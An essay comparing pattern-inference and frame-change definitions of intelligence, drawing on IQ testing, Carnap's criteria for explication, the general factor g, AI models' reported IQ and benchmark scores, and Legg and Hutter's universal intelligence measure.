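# Two definitions of intelligence, inferring patterns and changing the conceptual frame, and what each implies for claims about AI

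## Why the definition of intelligence matters for judging machines

Intelligence usually means the mental abilities behind learning, reasoning, judging and solving problems. Psychologists have measured it in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s, but neither field has settled on a definition. Two kinds of definition matter most in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). One equates intelligence with finding patterns and extending them to new cases. The other reserves the word for noticing that one's way of thinking about a problem is inadequate and replacing it.

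Matrix items are common in IQ tests. *The matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* (Chierchia, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2019) provides 80 of them for free use. Each is a three-by-three grid with abstract shapes in every cell except the bottom right, and the solver picks the missing shape from four options. In an easy item only the colour changes from cell to cell, while in a harder one the solver has to track changes in shape, colour and position at once. The 659 people in the study, aged 11 to 33, got about 69% of the items right, and a typical correct answer took about eight seconds.

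A person solving a matrix item knows from the start that the answer is one of four shapes. Anyone can see and name the properties that can vary. The solver only has to find the rule, and the answer follows from it.

In the nine-dot problem, nine dots are arranged in a three-by-three square, and the task is to connect them with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. Spiridonov, Loginov and colleagues note in *The Role of Motor Activity in Insight Problem Solving* (2019) that people usually begin by drawing along the outer sides of the square and then keep their lines inside it. In one earlier experiment they cite, nobody solved the problem.

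In one solution, the first line starts at the bottom left dot, runs up the left column and ends one space past the top dot. The second runs diagonally down through the middle dot of the top row and the middle dot of the right column, ending level with the bottom row and one space to its right. The third runs left along the bottom row to the starting dot. The fourth runs diagonally through the centre to the top right dot.

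Two of those turns lie on empty paper. The instructions don't forbid this, but most people act as though lines must turn on dots, and under that rule the problem has no solution. If every turn falls on a dot, the first line can cover three dots and each of the other three can add at most two, for a total of nine. To reach nine, every line must therefore run the full length of a row, column or diagonal, and such lines join end to end only at the corners. Four lines along the sides miss the centre dot. Replacing one side with a diagonal covers the centre but misses the middle dot of that side. Searching more carefully among paths that turn only on dots, or having a computer check them all, will only confirm that none of them works.

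The *frame* of a problem is the set of concepts, the space of possible answers and the standard of success used to pose it. *Pattern inference* means finding a regularity in given cases and extending it to new ones, using concepts already available. *Frame change* means altering the frame itself. The nine-dot problem calls for a mild frame change that psychologists call *restructuring*, in which the solver sees one problem differently but uses concepts they already had (line, dot, turn). The most extreme frame change is *concept creation*, in which somebody introduces a reusable concept that the earlier vocabulary lacked. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, are concerned with concept creation when they ask what it is about human minds that made it possible to invent quantum mechanics. Solving the nine-dot problem and inventing quantum mechanics are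 so different that success at one is weak evidence about the other.

Suppose a machine solves matrix items better than nearly any person but fails at problems like the nine dots. Two observers can agree on every result and still disagree about whether the machine is intelligent, without either making a factual mistake. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a real case, which began in 2023 when a team at Microsoft reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks) in the language model GPT-4. Supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. Pothos and Widdows come close to holding both positions in a single paper. They think chatbots can already meet the traditional notions of intelligence, but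 they still look for a special ingredient in human intelligence.

Many disputes about AI are factual. We need experiments to find out whether a given system can restructure a problem that is new to it, but how much the result matters depends on how we define intelligence.

### Seventy definitions and an older word

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 70-odd definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions vary widely. The American psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Alfred Binet, who devised the first standardised test with Théodore Simon in 1905, considered judgement, or good sense, its essential part. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined it as the ability to solve hard problems.

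The collection includes definitions based on both pattern inference and frame change, though not under those names. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two AI researchers, define intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense search space. This is skill within a frame, since the search space already exists. Hideyuki Nakashima, also an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability to process information properly in a complex environment, but adds that the criteria for "properly" are not set beforehand and the system has to acquire them as it goes. On that definition, part of being intelligent is working out what would count as success. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget combined the two. In his account, the mind fits new experience into its existing schemata and keeps modifying them because the new material never quite fits.

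Legg and Hutter think that many of the definitions have the same meaning in different words. They condense the recurring features into a single definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is a fair summary of much of the list, but it doesn't specify how the agent reaches its goals. It therefore leaves open whether changing the conceptual frame is essential to intelligence or just one useful method among others.

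Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, puts the word's history at over 600 years, of which roughly five centuries came before Binet's test. So a critic who objects that a high test score is not "real" intelligence may be appealing to the older, broad use of the word rather than inventing a new standard to protect human pride. Juan Huarte, a sixteenth-century Spanish physician in Legg and Hutter's list, defined intelligence as the ability to learn, exercise judgement and be imaginative. That definition is too loose to favour either side, because learning fits pattern inference well enough and imagination could mean many things.

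### What to ask of a definition

A descriptive definition, such as a dictionary entry for "intelligence", states how people actually use a word, and it is wrong if they use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) contrasts this kind with stipulative definitions, which assign a meaning regardless of earlier use. Between the two is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *explication*, which keeps a word's central uses and decides how the word should apply in other cases. Legg and Hutter's formula is an explication, and so is the view that only frame change should be called intelligence. A counterexample from ordinary speech can refute a descriptive definition, but for an explication it is only a drawback, which some other advantage may outweigh.

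Carnap gave four criteria for weighing such costs, and Chen applies them to intelligence.

The first requirement is similarity to ordinary use. The new concept should work in most cases where people used the old one, although Carnap allowed considerable differences. For example, the everyday word "fish" once included whales, and zoologists improved biology by adopting a narrower concept that excluded them. But the new concept can't differ too much. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact but unrelated to what people mean by intelligence.

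To be exact, a concept needs rules of use clear enough to connect it with the rest of science. For comparisons between people and machines, Chen also requires that the key words mean the same thing for both. "Memory" does not meet this requirement, because one can add more of it to a computer.

A fruitful concept helps scientists state general laws. Temperature is a good example. People went from calling things "warm" to comparing them as "warmer than" one another to measuring them in degrees, and scientists used that measurement in many laws. But a concept can be measurable without being fruitful. Carnap observed that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it. Chen looks for two signs that a definition of intelligence is fruitful: researchers can test for it with a reasonable amount of resources, and those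 who do better on the test also tend to do better in similar situations outside it.

Simplicity comes last, and Carnap used it mainly to break ties.

Chen runs six definitions through these criteria and finds fault with all of them.

| Intelligence is... | A main objection from Chen |
|---|---|
| what IQ tests measure | Infants and others who cannot take the test drop out, and a machine may score well because its training data resembled the test |
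| solving complex problems | "Complex" has no exact meaning that holds for people and machines alike |
| maximising reward | People and machines share no reward on which to compare them |
| adapting to many environments (Chen puts Legg and Hutter here) | Too broad: some viruses and tardigrades would qualify |
| learning efficiently | Children often learn better than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
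| predicting accurately | Weather forecasting systems would qualify, and someone who foresees rain may still leave the umbrella at home |

Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use are not intelligent by this standard, because they make no predictions without outside input and have no benefit of their own to pursue. This conclusion rests on the definition and a general description of how AI systems work, not on an experiment, so anyone who describes the systems differently will reach a different conclusion from the same definition. Chen also holds that any gain in predictive accuracy, even within one narrow domain, is a gain in intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with flatly denying that these agents are intelligent.

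Frame change hardly figures in any of this. Chen comes closest in describing creativity as the ability to think of many possible actions. In the nine-dot problem, thinking of more actions would help only if some of them were lines that leave the square, because paths that turn only on dots can't solve it.

Carnap's work on probability suggests an alternative to seeking a single definition of intelligence. When scholars of his time disagreed over the right definition of "probability", Carnap looked at what each was trying to define and found two different concepts: how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. He argued that each needed its own definition and that no broader concept covered both. Chen recounts this episode but still seeks a single definition, on the grounds that "more intelligent" ought to mean the same whether we are comparing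 two people or two machines. That aim is reasonable, but "intelligence" may still refer to two different things, pattern inference and frame change, much as "probability" referred to both support and frequency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, no explication is the correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes.

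This may seem to let people win any argument by redefining the word. The philosopher Peter Strawson raised a version of this objection in 1963, arguing that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and that we lose nothing when they disappear.

The exchange has returned with AI. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a numerical measure and considers the objection that this only redefines intelligence and does not show that machines have it. It replies that the objection presupposes some "real" intelligence that the measure fails to capture, whereas no consensus definition exists. That is true, but it does not settle the matter, because clear cases can exist without an agreed definition. People could recognise fish long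 before zoologists had a definition, and a definition that left out trout would have been a bad one at any time. The similarity criterion applies to clear cases like these.

### Definitions and tests

A definition of intelligence determines what the word applies to, while a test gathers evidence about whether it applies in a particular case. Boring deliberately removed this distinction by defining intelligence as the test score, but for everyone who keeps the distinction, a test can mislead.

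*An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* (Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) describes matrix tasks as strong but impure indicators of general intelligence. For example, people who design the items have to worry about shortcuts. If the wrong options are all small variations on the right one, a solver may be able to work out the answer from the options alone. If the designer builds the wrong options differently to prevent this, the right one may stand out before the solver has found all the rules. Each item had only four options, so Chierchia and colleagues could not block both shortcuts at once in the harder items. They gave some items one kind of wrong option and some the other.

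The nine-dot problem is also a weak test because anyone who has seen the answer can draw it from memory. Spiridonov and colleagues excluded six of the 45 volunteers in their first experiment who said they already knew the problem. That correction is harder to make for a machine, since the puzzle has been in print since 1907 and a language model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly met the solution. Chen raises the same difficulty about IQ tests, because the training data is now so vast that researchers can hardly tell how much of a test it already contains. A correct solution may therefore be good evidence of a frame change in a person who is new to the puzzle, but a machine that has already met the solution may only be reproducing it from memory.

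## Intelligence as what IQ tests measure

Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure sounds circular, but it depends on the empirical claim that a common factor helps on all mental tests. As Chen explains, Boring thought that every score mixes this factor with a special ability that helps only on the test at hand. Nobody can test the common factor by itself, but if a battery contains enough different tests, the special abilities should roughly cancel when the tester adds up the scores, and the total will mostly reflect the common factor.

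### The general factor

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. The correlations between tests were positive. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.) Spearman proposed that a single variable, *g* or general intelligence, accounted for all of these correlations.

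To extract g, psychologists look for the weighted total of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Suppose a group takes four tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.4. We first scale the tests so that each contributes one unit of variance (a measure of how much people differ), four in total. Because every pair correlates equally, the best total weights the tests equally. It accounts for 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2 of the four units, or 55%. If the tests were unrelated, no total could account for more than one unit, or 25%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40 to 60% for real batteries of human tests.

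Krakauer cites a study in which g-factors from independently constructed batteries correlated above 0.95, so the choice of tests seems to matter little. But these figures don't explain why the tests correlate. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations would appear without any general ability if each test drew on many small mental processes and different tests shared some of them. A more recent theory holds that abilities help each other grow during childhood. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier. On the last two accounts, g is a useful summary, like a stock market index, but doesn't cause anything.

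The dispute affects how to interpret a machine's test score. If g is a single capacity, a high score might be evidence that the machine has it. But g may only summarise how abilities correlate in people, in which case a machine built differently could score very well on one test without being any better at other tasks.

Many psychologists now arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. In 1943, Raymond Cattell introduced the best-known distinction among the broad abilities, between fluid and crystallized intelligence. *Fluid intelligence* is reasoning about new problems with little help from learned knowledge, while *crystallized intelligence* draws on what a person has learned, such as vocabulary. Pothos and Widdows note that fluid ability declines with age while crystallized ability grows.

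### From a raw score to an IQ

An IQ is a rank among people of the same age. The usual formula is:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average for the age group) ÷ (standard deviation for the age group)

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread around the average. Suppose a test has 36 items, and 30-year-olds get 24 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A 30-year-old who gets 31 right is seven items, or 1.4 standard deviations, above average, so their IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.4 = 121. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of 30-year-olds score lower. Now suppose 70-year-olds average 19 with the same standard deviation. A 70-year-old who gets 31 right has an IQ of 136, and about 99% of 70-year-olds score lower.

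The averages also change over time. Chen describes the Flynn effect, a rise in test scores of between 5 and 25 points per generation. Test publishers therefore have to keep recalculating the average, so someone who switches to a newer edition can lose points without becoming less capable. This is a problem for Boring's definition if we take it literally. Either our grandparents were much less intelligent than we are, which few researchers believe, or the same score doesn't always reflect the same amount of intelligence.

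### Inside a matrix item

John Raven published the first version of Raven's Progressive Matrices in 1938, and it became the standard test of fluid intelligence. In *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), the psychologists Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell analyzed the test's advanced version and found that five types of rule, alone or in combination, cover nearly all of its items.

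| Rule type | What happens along a row |
|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | Size, number or position changes by a regular step |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Combining the first two cells, or taking one away from the other, gives the third |
| Distribution of three values | Three versions of a feature appear once each, in any order |
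| Distribution of two values | Two of the cells have a feature and the other one lacks it |

The following item combines three of them. The top row contains one white circle, two white squares and three white triangles. The middle row contains one grey square, two grey triangles and three grey circles. The bottom row contains one black triangle, two black circles and an empty cell.

A solver might start by comparing neighbouring cells in the top row. The number of figures goes up by one each time (a progression), the shading stays white (a constant), and each shape appears once (a distribution of three). The middle row follows the same rules, with grey figures and the shapes in a different order. The missing cell in the bottom row must therefore contain three black squares, because the shading in that row is black and the square is the only shape it still lacks.

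The designer of this item chose the figures, the features that vary, the rules and the right answer before anyone tried to solve it. Other answers also fit some rule. A solver could claim that the last cell always repeats the shape in the first, and answer with three black circles. This answer counts as wrong because the designer's rules apply to every row in the same way and the rival rule doesn't. Part of the solver's job is to guess which rules a designer would find natural.

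Carpenter, Just and Shell also wrote two computer programs that solved Raven items, one about as well as the typical student in their sample and the other about as well as the best. The researchers described the figures by hand and built in the types of rule to look for. The better program differed mainly in that it could handle the most abstract type of rule and keep track of several goals at once. So a program from 1990 could keep up with strong students almost purely by inferring patterns, using concepts that people had supplied in advance.

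Some hard items do require a small amount of restructuring. The solver has to work out which parts of one cell correspond to which parts of the next, and the obvious pairing, say by shape, is wrong. The solver then has to switch to another, such as pairing by position, though the alternatives still come from a short list of visible features.

### What IQ predicts in people

Pothos and Widdows say that intelligence tests help to predict longevity, health, job performance and academic success, among other outcomes. Chen cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence tests and tests of complex problem solving. That is a substantial correlation by the standards of psychology, but scores on one kind of test account for only about 18% of the variance in the other (0.43 squared).

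The definition of intelligence that psychologists most often quote is much broader than any test. The American psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted it for a 1994 newspaper statement with 52 signatories, which the journal *Intelligence* reprinted in 1997 as *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Under this definition, intelligence also involves making sense of one's surroundings and figuring out what to do, and is more than book learning or skill at taking tests.

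Real tests sample only a fraction of the abilities in Gottfredson's definition. *IQ Test Questions* (Warne, 2026), a guide from a company that sells an IQ test, sorts test items into six families: verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning, fluid reasoning, spatial ability, working memory and processing speed. A test that lasts an hour or two can't measure how well a person plans over months or learns from years of experience. The signatories could still say that IQ tests measure intelligence well, because in people the tested abilities correlate with many untested ones. A score is evidence about the rest of the definition only as long as those correlations hold.

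Even in people, IQ scores are weak evidence of some kinds of good thinking. In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that the tests were never built to measure rationality, which he defines as forming beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. A test shows how well people reason when they are given a problem and told to do their best, but not whether they would notice the problem unprompted or look for evidence against their own opinions. Stanovich reports that people with high scores are about as prone as anyone else to judge evidence in ways that favour what they already believe.

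### What machines score

TrackingAI, a website that gives IQ tests to AI models, uses two tests. One is a public online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. The other is an "offline" test whose items the site has kept off the internet. Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), an article in a Croatian computing magazine, reports that the Mensa test has 35 visual puzzles. Models that can process images get the original pictures, and the rest get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, the site may ask up to ten times.

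In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on the public test but only 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Among people, 136 would be in the top 1% and 116 in about the top 15%. The best public scores have since reached 145 and, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*, 150. The best unpublished scores now match o3's 2025 public score. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高*, a Taiwanese news report from July 2026, gives 136 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra on the unpublished test, and 130 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

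Having seen the public test during training may explain part of o3's 20-point gap, but the two tests have different items and could also differ in difficulty for a machine. The rise from 116 to 136 on the unpublished test is better evidence of real improvement, since a model can't have memorised items it never saw. It could still have had a great deal of practice, because the same few rule types appear in thousands of published matrix puzzles, whereas the norms for people assume that they come to the test fairly fresh. Warne says that publishers of professional tests keep their items secret, but secrecy doesn't prevent practice on similar items.

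How the tester presents the puzzles also makes a large difference. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, a Turkish article, reproduces TrackingAI's results on the public test for April 2026. The results list several models twice, once given the puzzles in words and once given the pictures.

| Model | Score with descriptions | Score with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
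| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude 4.6 Opus drops from the top few per cent of people to about the bottom 12% between two versions of what is supposed to be the same test. GPT-5.4 Pro rises 72 points, which is so far out of line with the other models that I suspect a technical fault in the text version.

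Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, discuss a similar gap on Raven's matrices, where the top models did 15 to 40 points better with text than with images. They conclude that the models reason well enough but have trouble seeing. This is plausible, but a text description also makes the problem easier to solve. Whoever writes "three black squares" has already decided that number, shading and shape matter, much as Carpenter, Just and Shell did for their programs. Given the picture, the model has to pick out those features itself. Whatever the cause, some AI systems no longer show this gap. ETtoday reports that the vision versions of GPT-5.6 also scored 136 on the unpublished test.

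If intelligence is what IQ tests measure, then GPT-5.6 is more intelligent than about 99% of people, provided the tests measure the same thing in machines as in people, which is doubtful.

### Is there a g for language models?

In 2024, the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac repeated Spearman's analysis with 591 models in place of people and 12 AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. According to Krakauer's summary, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than is usual in people. Ilić and Gignac nonetheless preferred to call this factor achievement, because the benchmarks seemed to reflect crystallized intelligence and showed little evidence of fluid intelligence.

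Krakauer's own study covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 with scores on all five main benchmarks, one factor accounts for 90% of the variance. Much of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything. Giving arithmetic, vocabulary and running tests to children aged 4 to 16 would also produce a large general factor, because the older children would do better on all three. When Krakauer removes the trend over time, the factor shrinks to 77%, which is still large.

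The general factor may also be weakening. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, it accounts for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer, it accounts for 64%. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are specialising, but warns that four models are too few to confirm it. Another possible explanation is that once the leading models all score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so correlations with other benchmarks tend to fall.

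Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations turn negative once the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24. I don't think this average means much. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, and if some are positive, others must be negative. This alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern within the remainders is more interesting. Competition mathematics goes together with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

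A strong general factor among models would mean that models that beat others on one benchmark tend to beat them on the rest. It wouldn't show that the factor is the same one Spearman found in people, because shared training text, or the same companies working on the same list of benchmarks, could produce it.

### Why a rank among people may not carry over

Before psychologists compare two groups on a test, they check for *measurement invariance*, which means that two people with the same ability have the same chance of getting an item right, whichever group they belong to. If an item about cricket is harder for Americans than for equally able Britons, it doesn't measure the same thing in both countries.

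Models can easily fail to meet this condition. A person with normal eyesight sees the figures in a matrix item without effort, but seeing them may have been most of the difficulty for Claude 4.6 Opus. Models can also fail at things that people rarely find hard. iClarified's *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (2026) describes a test of whether models can answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. Even the leading models still make mistakes on it. A person who solves the hardest matrix items can usually be trusted with easy questions, and we infer this partly from a high IQ, but we can't infer it about a model in the same way.

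The computer scientists David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo made the general case in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012). One of their examples was a program that Pritika Sanghi wrote with Dowe in 2003. It had fewer than a thousand lines of code and used a few tricks for common types of question, such as continuing a series of numbers. It scored close to the human average on many IQ tests. Nobody thought it was as intelligent as an average person, and its creators had not intended it to be. In people, an average score on number series is a sign of many other abilities, none of which the program had.

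Separate norms for machines would have no independent population to sample. A human norm group is drawn from a population that exists independently of the test, but anyone can raise or lower the machine average by running a million copies of a good model or writing a million programs that guess at random. Chen adds that separate norms would give "IQ" two meanings and defeat the purpose of comparing machines with people. Human norms, however, can understate a machine's progress. A machine that goes from 50 to 55 may have improved a great deal, even though five points look minor on a scale that reflects how people differ.

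The research group Epoch AI avoids the problem by ranking models only against each other. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. These scores look like IQs, but the index doesn't rank people, so the scores can't be compared with a person's IQ. A single score also doesn't show that Astra leads in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

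A high score on unpublished matrix puzzles is good evidence that a model can find the kind of rule those puzzles use. It is much weaker evidence for everything else the same score would suggest about a person.

### A test battery as a definition of AGI

If one score can't stand in for the rest, the natural remedy is to test the rest directly, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading version of the hierarchy with g at the top. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

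| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

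Hendrycks and colleagues use "on-the-spot reasoning" to mean something close to fluid intelligence. They give it no extra weight, even though tests of it strongly predict people's performance on other mental tests, because they don't assume that the correlation holds for AI. They keep the list of abilities that psychologists found by studying correlations in people, but they don't use those correlations as a reason to trust any one part of the list.

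Raven's matrices account for at most 4% of the total, however well a model does on them. The researchers use two private sets, each with a version in pictures and a version in words. For each version, a model gets nothing if it scores below the human median, 1% if it reaches the median and 2% if it reaches the 90th percentile. This scoring still relies on human ranks, but only to set pass marks for one skill.

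The total is a sum, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with nothing for long-term memory storage and have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. If we took the geometric mean (multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root), GPT-5 would get zero. They also acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. Other people who grade the same model by hand may arrive at a different total.

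*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the proposal for taking its abilities from an existing theory, since nobody can then quietly drop those on which a favourite model does badly. But it points out that the definition doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions, which is different from covering many domains. The definition also leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough. Stanovich makes a similar complaint about IQ tests, where people are also given the problems to solve.

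Others doubt that the list is complete. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-authored the definition, has since used other criteria. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus responded to a September 2026 claim that AGI had arrived, and cited ten requirements from a bet. Some of these look to Forrester more like superintelligence.

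The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition lists total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models have appeared since. Khoja, also a co-author, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly available model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

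The skill in the battery closest to frame change is adaptation. A typical test of it is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, and is told only whether each choice was right. The tester later switches to another rule, such as shape, without warning. The person has to notice that the old rule has stopped working and look for a new one. This is still a mild demand, since colour, shape and number are visible on every card from the start. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, but the skill is worth 1% of the total, so a system could pass Khoja's 95% mark without it.

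## Intelligence as prediction, learning and success in any environment

Even a broad battery of tests takes its content from human abilities and its pass marks from human scores. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for an absolute measure instead, partly because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others. Their measure builds on a theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s.

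### Solomonoff induction

Suppose an IQ test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but Legg and Hutter point out that 58 also fits a rule. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 58 when k is 5. Both rules fit the first four numbers, but people prefer 10 because its rule, 2k, is simpler. Test designers mark 10 as correct for the same reason.

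Solomonoff made this preference exact. In *Solomonoff induction*, every computer program whose output begins with the observed data counts as a hypothesis about what comes next. A program n bits long (a bit is a single 0 or 1) gets a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a particular next number is the combined weight of the programs that predict it, divided by the combined weight of the programs that fit the data so far.

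The full list of programs is infinite, but three of them, with made-up lengths, are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 2k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Start at 2 and keep adding 2 | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 10 |
| Print the values of the polynomial | 16 bits | 1/65,536 | 58 |

The weights are in the ratio 64 to 16 to 1, so 10 has a probability of 80/81, or about 98.8%, and 58 has the remaining 1.2%. If the next number is 58, the first two programs drop out and the polynomial gets all the weight. Learning consists entirely of discarding the programs that the data contradict and rescaling the rest.

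This is a surprisingly fast way to learn. If some n-bit program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, a predictor that always bets on the digit with more weight behind it makes at most n mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 (the usual version guarantees this by using a code in which no program is the beginning of another), and it can't fall below 2^(−n), because the true program has that weight and is never eliminated.

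The predictor never has to generate a new hypothesis, because its list includes every program from the start. People disagree about whether the list also includes every possible concept.

### Prediction as compression

A short program that prints a long piece of data is a compressed version of it. The length of the shortest such program is the data's *Kolmogorov complexity*, or K. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most long strings of random digits have no description much shorter than the string itself.

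Prediction and compression are also linked at each step of a sequence. If a predictor gives probability p to the next item, a good code can store that item in about log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make the file shorter. In the example above, 10 would take about 0.02 bits and 58 about 6.3 bits. AI companies use the same quantity to train language models, adjusting each model so that the next piece of text would take fewer bits to store.

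Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, considers compression a large part of intelligence. In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes the history of science as a history of compression. Astronomers collected huge numbers of seemingly random observations of stars and planets, then found models from which they could recover the observations.

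### Legg and Hutter's formula

A system that only predicts doesn't have to act on its predictions, so Legg and Hutter add actions and rewards. In every round, an environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and switch.

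The *universal intelligence* of an agent is its expected success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that produces the next observation and reward, possibly with some chance involved.
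- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. One environment rewards an agent whenever it chooses "up" rather than "down", another whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the third for winning at chess. The first agent plays chess perfectly but acts at random in the other two environments. The second is a simple learner that remembers which actions earned rewards but can't play chess.

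| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternating pays | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.095** | **0.163** |

The chess program's total is 0.5/8 + 0.5/16 + 1/1,024. Perfect chess contributes only the last term, which is less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise expect even a very basic learner to outrank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because Deep Blue can't exploit the simplest regularity outside chess.

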